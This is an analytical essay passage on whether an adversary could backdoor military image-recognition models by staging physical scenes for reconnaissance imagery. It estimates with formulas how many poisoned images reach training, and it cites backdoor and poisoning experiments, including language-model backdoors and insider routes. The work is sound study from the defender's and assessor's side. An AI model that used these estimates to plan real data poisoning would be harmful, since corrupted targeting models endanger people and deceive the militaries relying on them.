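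Labelling is expensive, so developers often let the current model suggest which pictures people should label next. Specialists call this active learning. One common rule gives each picture the score

1 − p

where p is the probability that the model assigns to its favourite answer. A picture that the model calls a tanker with 99% confidence scores 0.01, and one that it calls a tanker with 55% confidence scores 0.45. The people then label the pictures with the highest scores.

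The same quantity determines how much a correctly labelled picture changes the model during training, as long as the model's top prediction is correct. Active learning therefore selects the pictures that will change the model most. This both helps and hinders an opponent, because a bomber covered in tyres or a slightly odd dummy scores high, while an ordinary tanker with a trailer under its wing scores low and its picture may never reach a labeller.

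Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher tested an attack on this process in *Double-Cross Attacks* (2021). They designed a pattern that made the model uncertain enough to send the picture for labelling and misled the human labeller into giving the label the attacker wanted. Once the developers retrained the model, the pattern worked as a backdoor. The attack succeeded against several image classifiers, and the team also tried it with human labellers on a commercial Amazon platform. Their attacker computed the pattern digitally and submitted the pictures directly to the system, which an opponent with dummies and paint can't do. No public experiment seems to have repeated the test with physical scenes or aerial pictures.

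The advantage would probably not last. Once the model has learned from the first few dummies, it classifies similar ones with high confidence and stops selecting them for labelling, so r falls from above 1 to below 1. An opponent who kept repeating one scene might get only a handful of pictures labelled, whereas the model would keep selecting new types of scene.

### Training on pictures that nobody labelled

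A model can also learn from the unlabelled images in an archive. In one common method, the training program crops two random pieces from each image and adjusts the model until it gives them similar embeddings. The developers then fine-tune the model on a small labelled set. The first stage can use every image in the archive, including those no analyst has opened, so most of the selection described so far no longer applies.

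Staged scenes might work well in self-supervised training. If one piece of a picture shows the trailer and another shows the tanker's tail, training pulls the two embeddings together. The weakness of correctly labelled scenes may not apply, because there is no label that the model could learn to predict from the wings alone. Saha and colleagues found something similar in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2022). They added a small patch to half the pictures of one class, or 0.5% of an unlabelled set of 100 classes. Several training methods then produced models that linked the patch to the class, even though the labelled pictures in the second stage were clean. Half of a class is a high share for an experiment, but an opponent could plausibly stage that share at its own bases in peacetime.

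In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) made a model misclassify one chosen picture by poisoning only 0.1% of the unlabelled data. The poison was a series of computed blends between a labelled picture and the target, which no arrangement of real objects could reproduce.

By contrast, an opponent controls only a tiny share of a broad archive. NGA says its unclassified data lake, a shared store for developers inside and outside government, holds 1.4 million images from commercial satellites and other sources. If an opponent had staged 0.001% to 1% of them, the range estimated earlier for wide-area imagery, that would be 14 to 14,000 images. Fourteen would almost certainly have no effect. It is unknown whether 14,000 would be enough in a set of large satellite scenes, though that is more than the number of poisoned images in any image experiment described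 so far.

Militaries also start from models that companies have trained on other data. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) reports that commercial AI laboratories are working with armed forces to fine-tune general models on military data, and argues that this gives an adversary more ways to attack. A poisoned picture in the company's data could affect the military model without passing through a military archive. In the tests on detectors, fine-tuning on clean pictures removed some backdoors but left others.

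### Bought and public pictures

Some military software is trained entirely on data that anyone can collect. CSIS reports that ZIR, a Ukrainian module that recognises tanks, artillery and other targets for strike drones, uses a model trained on open-source data. Other companies get training images from social media.

If developers train on downloaded images, an opponent can photograph its own staged vehicles from every angle and publish the pictures with its own captions, without waiting for a satellite to capture them. It could also alter the pixels, which would allow stronger attacks that staging alone can't achieve. The developers still decide what to download and how to label it, and they may distrust a sudden supply of sharp photographs of one tank.

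Purchased satellite images give the opponent less freedom, and in 2026 governments began to affect the supply. The American government has pressed satellite companies to limit what they publish, and several have complied, according to the July Breaking Defense opinion article *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*. The article doesn't name the companies or areas, and limits on publication don't necessarily stop private sales to governments.

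How the limits affect poisoning depends on when the staging began. If it began after the limits, the staged pictures never reach developers who rely on public imagery. If it began before, the staged pictures stay in circulation and fewer clean ones are added to dilute them. For example, if 40 of 400 public pictures of an aircraft show a staged scene, adding 200 clean ones would lower the staged share of that class from 10% to 6.7%. A strict limit would block the new pictures and keep the share at 10%. A government with enough influence over the companies could in principle release the staged pictures and hold back the rest, but nobody has reported such a case.

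### The training cut-off

A picture that arrives after the training cut-off has no effect on that version of the model. If labelling takes L days, the developers retrain every T days, and training and testing take D days, the average time between taking a picture and using a model that learned from it is

L + T/2 + D

An image takes an average of 43 days to go from collection to a tested model if labelling takes two weeks, retraining is monthly, and training and testing take two weeks. The average is about 11 months if labelling takes 60 days, retraining is yearly, and training and testing take 90 days.

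Labelling time also makes the real deadline earlier than the cut-off. If a base yields half a usable picture a day and staging runs from 1 October to a cut-off on 1 April, the sensors collect 91 staged pictures. If labelling takes 60 days, only the 61 collected before 31 January can become training data.

Few retraining intervals have been published. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers retrain models often to keep up with new decoys and camouflage, and Odessa Journal describes the training of Avengers as continuous, but neither gives a number of days. The closest figure comes from Zvook, which detects drones and missiles with a network of microphones. Its team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon, then updates the sensors remotely. Collecting enough pictures of a rare vehicle would probably take longer, because the microphones run all the time, while a drone has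 to find the vehicle first.

CEPA points out that Russian crews keep adding cages and improvised armour to their tanks, so a model trained on older pictures may no longer recognise them. Recent pictures therefore take priority in retraining, and they are the ones an opponent can still influence. Old footage also becomes less useful as forces move. The Avengers team started with fixed cameras along main roads, which stopped being much help once Russian forces left northern Ukraine in 2022.

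### What happens at the next retraining

A later version's exposure to the staged pictures depends on how developers train it. If they train from scratch on the whole archive, the staged pictures remain but make up a smaller share as clean ones are added. If 40 of a class's 400 pictures are staged and 400 clean ones are added each year, the staged share of that class falls from 10% to 5% after one year and 3.3% after two. A backdoor could survive this if it depends on the number of staged pictures, but it would weaken if clean pictures counteract it.

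If the developers instead continue from the old model and train only on new pictures, later clean data can gradually wear the backdoor away, as it did in the language-model tests. If they train from scratch on only the last two years of pictures, the poison disappears two years after the staging stops. An opponent who can't tell which method the developers use would have to keep the trailers out until it wants to use them.

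The backdoor stops working sooner if the adversary uses it, because analysts who discover that the model has misread an aircraft can add the pictures to the next training set with the right labels. Those pictures directly contradict the false pattern, so a few may be enough to remove it. A military that retrains every month would then have the fault for weeks, and one that retrains every year might have it for most of a year, unless somebody switched the model off first.

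### What an outsider could work out

An opponent can learn the rough outline of a labelling programme from public documents. These show how much the United States may spend, which companies do the work, and that NGA's unclassified store includes pictures from firms such as Planet, Capella and ICEYE. They also show that Avengers covers tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. If the opponent learned that a new vehicle type had been added to that list, it could guess that labellers had recently collected examples of it.

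The details that decide whether a particular image becomes training data are harder to get, because the published sources don't give the sampling rule, how developers remove duplicates, the exact class names or the date of the next cut-off. In the tanker example, the class share could be anywhere from about 1% to 36% if the sampling rule is unknown.

The opponent could learn more from a captured drone. If it could run the drone's model, it could input pictures of tankers with and without trailers and measure how the output differs. Ukrainian companies encrypt the software on their drones partly to stop the other side from analysing it. Even a successful test would cover only one small model, made for one type of drone. The larger models that search satellite imagery might have been trained on different pictures.

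An opponent could also learn about the training data from people with access to it. Ukraine vets the companies that train on its data, and developers send their code to a protected platform without being able to copy the images, an official told United24 Media in *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. But those developers may still know when the last update arrived and which vehicles it covered. More than a hundred companies and several governments take part, so an opponent has many people it could try to recruit.

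## Estimating whether enough poisoned images get through

An opponent with no source inside the labelling programme can only estimate how much of its staging reaches the training set. The estimate multiplies the steps together:

poisoned training images = usable images of staged scenes × share selected × share given the label the attack needs × share surviving duplicate removal and screening

An image is usable if it was taken while the display was in place and shows the trigger clearly. A sharp picture doesn't count if a wing hides the trailer.

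The selection share depends on how the developers choose training pictures. It is 0.1 if they label one picture in ten at random, 1 if they label every picture of a rare aircraft, and 0 if they train only on data from elsewhere. A picture that arrives after the training cut-off also counts as not selected.

The label share depends on what the opponent stages. An opponent who parks a yellow trailer beside a real tanker needs only the correct label, "tanker", which an analyst will nearly always give. A dummy aircraft works only if the analyst mistakes it for a real one. An analyst who isn't fooled may label it "decoy", which is worse for the opponent than losing the picture, because the model then learns to tell dummies from real aircraft.

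The survival share accounts for poisoned images removed as near-duplicates or rejected by screening. Staged scenes contain no odd patch for screening to detect, so duplicate removal probably eliminates more of the opponent's images than screening does.

### Factors that affect each other

The formula is exact if each share is measured among the pictures that remain after the previous steps. An estimator is more likely to have a separate average for each step, and multiplying those averages gives the right answer only if the factors are unrelated.

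Suppose half the staged pictures show slightly odd dummies and half show convincing ones. The developers let their current model choose uncertain pictures for labelling, and it picks 18% of the odd ones and 2% of the convincing ones, an average of 10%. The labellers accept 65% of the odd dummies as real aircraft and 95% of the convincing ones, an average of 80%. The two averages multiply to 8%, but the true share is

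(18% × 65% + 2% × 95%) / 2 = 6.8%

because the pictures most likely to reach a labeller are also the least likely to fool one.

The share of pictures selected also affects how many are removed as duplicates. If a base yields a usable picture every two days and the developers take one in ten, the chosen pictures are about 20 days apart and will differ in weather and shadow. If the developers take them all, many more will look alike, and a filter will discard a larger share. Selecting ten times as many pictures therefore leaves fewer than ten times as many after filtering.

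### A hypothetical year

Suppose an opponent stages scenes at ten sites for a year, and each site yields 0.5 usable pictures a day, the rate worked out earlier for a base with two good satellite passes a day. That makes 10 × 0.5 × 365 = 1,825 usable pictures. Suppose also that the developers select 10% of them, that 80% of those get the label the attack needs, and that half of the remainder survive. No military has published any of these shares, so the values are invented. The result is

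1,825 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 73

poisoned training images, or 4% of the usable pictures. If labelling takes 60 days and the training cut-off falls on the last day of the year, the final two months of pictures arrive too late and the number drops to 61.

Seventy-three is the average number of poisoned pictures that get through. If each picture passed or failed independently, the number would usually fall between 57 and 89. But pictures of one campaign tend to pass or fail together, because the same labelling guide and filter apply to all of them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the labellers accept the whole display and a 20% chance that they see through it, and the filter keeps either everything or nothing, with even odds. Then there is a 40% chance that all 182 or so selected pictures get through and a 60% chance that none do, which still averages 73.

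Selection can also be all-or-nothing. If each of the ten sites has a 10% chance of being in the labelling programme, there is a 35% chance that none of them is, in which case the opponent's year of moving trailers has no effect.

### Four yardsticks

The experiments described earlier give four numbers to compare with 73. The table also shows how much staging each number would require if 4% gets through, as in the hypothetical case.

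| Yardstick | Poisoned images needed | Usable images needed | Time at ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of an aircraft type with 400 labelled objects | 40 | 1,000 | 200 days |
| Face experiment with real objects | 76–143 | 1,900–3,575 | 380–715 days |
| Language-model backdoor | 250 | 6,250 | 3.4 years |
| 0.9% of 100,000 images, from the umbrella experiment | 900 | 22,500 | 12.3 years |

If each picture shows one staged aircraft, the hypothetical campaign easily passes the first yardstick, just misses the second and falls well short of the others. With six aircraft per picture, the average in the MAR20 dataset, 73 pictures would contain 438 poisoned examples, more than every yardstick except the last. But six tankers on one apron are less effective for poisoning than six tankers in separate pictures.

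None of the four is a proven threshold for staged reconnaissance scenes. The 250 figure comes from text, where the true minimum may be lower. The 76 to 143 photographs in the face experiment carried false labels and made up most of the target person's class.

The 0.9% figure also comes from false or deleted labels. Applying it to 100,000 images assumes that the share of poisoned images matters, not their number. If the number matters instead, the benchmark is about 1,065 poisoned images, whatever the size of the archive.

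The 10% figure is the closest match because it is the only one from an attack with correct labels and unedited photographs. It is also the figure the campaign passes most easily, but at 10% the attack failed completely for four of the five pairs of people in the main test.

### Which uncertainty matters most

The next table varies one factor at a time and holds the others fixed. The ranges are judgements. The low collection rate is for a satellite operator that uses 5% of good passes instead of half, and the high rate is for one that uses all of them. The low survival share is for a screen that catches 95% of the poisoned images.

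| Factor | Low | Hypothetical case | High | Poisoned training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share selected | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 7 to 730 |
| Usable pictures per site per day | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 7 to 146 |
| Share surviving | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 7 to 146 |
| Share with the needed label | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 18 to 91 |

Selection has by far the widest range. It is also something the opponent cannot observe from its own airfields, unlike the clouds over them.

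The campaign gets almost no images through if every factor is at its low value and 3,650 if every factor is at its high value. Both extremes are unlikely. A rough estimate of the odds in between assumes that the factors are independent and that each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, so that a selection share between 0.01 and 0.1 is as likely as one between 0.1 and 1. The median is then about 8 images, far below the 73 in the hypothetical case, because three of the four values in that case are near the top of their ranges. The chance of getting at least 40 images through is about one in five, and the chance of at least 250 is about one in thirty. Selection accounts for roughly half of the spread. These odds depend on ranges that are guesses, but they suggest that the hypothetical case is fairly favorable to the adversary.

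The ranking changes if the attack needs a certain share of the class rather than a fixed number of pictures. Suppose the sensors also took 7,300 ordinary pictures of the same aircraft type, and all those selected keep their label and pass the filters. Selecting 10% of all the pictures then gives 73 staged pictures and 730 ordinary ones, so the staged pictures make up 9% of the class. Random selection doesn't change that share on average, so the selection factor no longer matters. Neither does the collection rate, if the same satellites took both kinds of picture.

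The survival share then matters most. Raising it from 0.05 to 1 moves the class share from 1% to 17%, if the filtering of ordinary pictures stays the same. When labels are correct, successful poisoning probably depends on the class share, so an opponent limited to staging should probably worry less about how many pictures the developers label than about how many of its tankers are ever photographed without trailers.

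The number of poisoned images needed is very uncertain. The reference figures range from 40 to 900, and the true number could lie outside that range. To reduce this uncertainty, the opponent would need experiments with aircraft, real objects and correct labels, which it could run on its own imagery, rather than better information about the other side's labelling programme.

The opponent can control some factors, but only within limits. If the selection share were 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would have to stage at 100 sites or continue for ten years to compensate, and no air force keeps its tankers at 100 bases. The opponent may do better with a rare aircraft. A heavy bomber with a single base would yield about 182 usable pictures a year, but if the developers label every picture of it they can find, the same label and survival shares again leave 73.

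### No way to check the result

Researchers who poison a model can test it right away and try again with more poisoned images. An opponent that stages scenes normally sees neither the training set nor the model, so it can't tell whether the developers used its pictures or whether using them changed the model.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes membership inference, the usual method for finding out whether a model has trained on a particular example. The attacker gives the model the example and checks how confident it is, because models are often more confident about examples from their training data. This requires access to both the model and the example, which here is a picture on the other side's servers. Even with both, the opponent would learn only that the developers had used the picture, not that the model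 relies on the trailer.

The opponent could instead test the backdoor in the open, by leaving tankers out without their trailers and watching for a reaction. The trouble is that militaries seldom react visibly to the sight of a parked tanker. Suppose the opponent starts with a 20% belief that the backdoor works. If it does work, there is a 95% chance of seeing no reaction, and if it doesn't, there is still an 80% chance. After one quiet test, the opponent's belief should rise to

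(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 23%

Ten quiet tests would raise it to about 58% if they were independent. But every test also gives the other side clean images that could weaken the backdoor.

Any signal would also come late, perhaps 43 days to 11 months after the picture was taken, based on the earlier estimates. By the time the opponent noticed an effect, a newer version might have replaced the model that caused it.

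The adversary can instead rehearse on a copy of the model. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, measured how well this works for evasion. The target was a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 73% accuracy. An attacker with complete knowledge of the classifier cut its accuracy by 65 percentage points. An attacker that had to collect its own training data and guessed the classifier's design wrongly still cut it by 55 points. Blurring the attacker's training data to imitate a different sensor reduced the attack's effect by another 2 points.

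Not knowing the model made surprisingly little difference, at least when the attacker could edit every pixel of the test pictures. There is less reason to expect the same for staged poisoning. In a rehearsal, the opponent could see how a model responds to 73 staged pictures among a known number of clean ones, but it would have to choose both numbers itself. It could reasonably conclude that 73 pictures are enough in its own copy even if the real training set contains none.

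Without feedback, an opponent also doesn't know when to stop. It may keep staging scenes for years after a new filter starts removing every picture, or give up a month before the first pictures enter a training run. It also has to decide whether to risk real aircraft on a deception without having seen any evidence that it works.

### Quantity in the military assessments

Military writers have reached different conclusions about poisoning and related attacks, partly because they considered different attackers and none of them measured how many staged reconnaissance images it takes to poison a model.

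Major Aaron Conti, the American Army lawyer who wrote the Lieber Institute post in favour of covert poisoning, is the most optimistic about the attacker's chances. He calls such operations viable and relatively cheap. However, he considers the surest route, an engineer on the other side who works for the attacker, to be also the hardest and riskiest. As an alternative, he proposes slow poisoning through small, cumulative distortions. He gives no number of examples, poisoning rate or cost for either method.

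The formula shows why an insider would be so useful to an adversary. If an insider can add images directly to the training set, no satellite has to capture them, no selection rule has to favour them and no analyst has to misread them. An insider needs only 250 images to place 250 poisoned ones, compared with the 6,250 usable pictures needed by the staging campaign in the hypothetical case. An insider may also be able to write false labels, which makes each image more effective, and can report whether the files are still there on the day of training.

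Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories similarly argue that once attackers have access to the computers, conventional cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model. Their argument supports Conti's preference for inside access, but it doesn't show that arranging trailers on an airfield would work.

Conti is also more cautious about poisoning's effects than his title suggests. He argues that corrupted training data would make misidentification statistically more likely, not that it would "ensure" it. He expects attackers to have a better chance of success if they combine poisoning with camouflage and decoys. Making misidentification more likely would presumably take fewer poisoned images than creating a reliable backdoor, but he doesn't estimate how many.

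In the RAND report, Zhang and colleagues were much more sceptical, but they studied evasion. They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects are a smaller risk to the American military than academic research implies. They printed colourful patterns designed to confuse object detectors, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. The attacker in this test had full knowledge of all three detectors. Digital versions of the patterns reduced detection to nearly zero, but the printed ones stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve them. The team thought a pattern might have to be at least as large as a football field to work from realistic distances.

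A poisoning trigger has to be visible and consistent but doesn't need fine detail, so a plain yellow trailer might work at distances where a printed pattern fails. The gap between the digital and physical results is still a reason not to take the four yardsticks at face value, since two of them come from experiments whose training sets contained no photographed triggers.

According to a calculation in the report, even if an attack fooled the detector in 99% of video frames, the detector would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. At 30 frames a second, a backdoor that worked on 90% of frames would fail about three times a second. Errors probably cluster in neighbouring frames, which would make the real gaps between detections longer. But success rates in poisoning experiments are usually per picture, and hiding a tanker from a circling drone requires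 a much higher rate than hiding it in a single satellite image. At 90% success per picture, ten independent satellite images have a 65% chance of including at least one that the model reads correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated small radar reflectors on military vehicles. The reflectors lowered a detector's score for finding and naming the vehicles from 57% to 32%, and retraining with reflectors present brought it back to 56%. Retraining therefore makes the reflectors less useful for evasion, but it slightly helps an opponent who wants to poison the model. It puts altered scenes into the training set, so their selection share rises towards 1, as with the tyre-covered bombers at Engels.

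The team recommends combining several kinds of sensor, because a printed pattern that confuses a camera doesn't affect radar. This would also make poisoning harder if separate models handle camera and radar images, since the opponent would need enough poisoned examples in each training set.

Strom is the only one of these writers who ran a poisoning experiment, and he fixed the number of poisoned data points at one. His ratio of about 165 between poisoning and evasion therefore measures the size of a change to a single point. It can't be converted into a number of photographs, because an opponent can't make one picture of a trailer 165 times stronger.

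After poisoning, the simple classifiers were on average only 77.5% as accurate as before, a loss that ordinary testing would expose. He also found that an attacker who knew the general distribution of the data, but not the actual training points, was at a considerable disadvantage. He inferred from this, and from rounding errors in his own calculations, that real attacks would need a healthy margin over the theoretical minimum. The hypothetical campaign would also need a margin. Even if each picture passed or failed independently, an opponent would have to aim to get about 91 images through on average to have a 95% chance of getting at least 76 through. If the pictures passed or failed together, no margin would give it that assurance.

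Hershkovitz's memorandum, written from the defender's perspective, advises those responsible for military and intelligence systems to assume that some poisoning will occur. He offers this as a planning rule and gives no probability. His section on military systems lists possible consequences, such as failing to detect enemy forces and attacking friendly ones, but does not quantify them.

The figures elsewhere in the memorandum come from other people's research. Hershkovitz writes that efficient attacks often need less than 5–10% of a dataset, which would mean up to 10,000 images in an archive of 100,000. He also writes that absolute numbers matter more than percentages, citing the language-model experiments behind the figure of 250. For a large archive, the two claims imply very different numbers of poisoned images, and neither is based on staged scenes. He says many detection methods barely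 beat chance when less than 1% of the data is poisoned. The 73 images would be 0.07% of an archive of 100,000, so if he is right, a check of the finished model could easily miss the fault.

A defender that follows his advice can measure most of the formula, which gives it an advantage over the opponent. It could photograph its own aircraft or vehicles beside an unusual but harmless object, send the pictures through the normal process and count how many reach the training set with the expected label. That would replace three guessed shares with measured ones. It could then train one copy of the model with those pictures and one without, to see whether the object makes any difference. No military appears to have published such a test.
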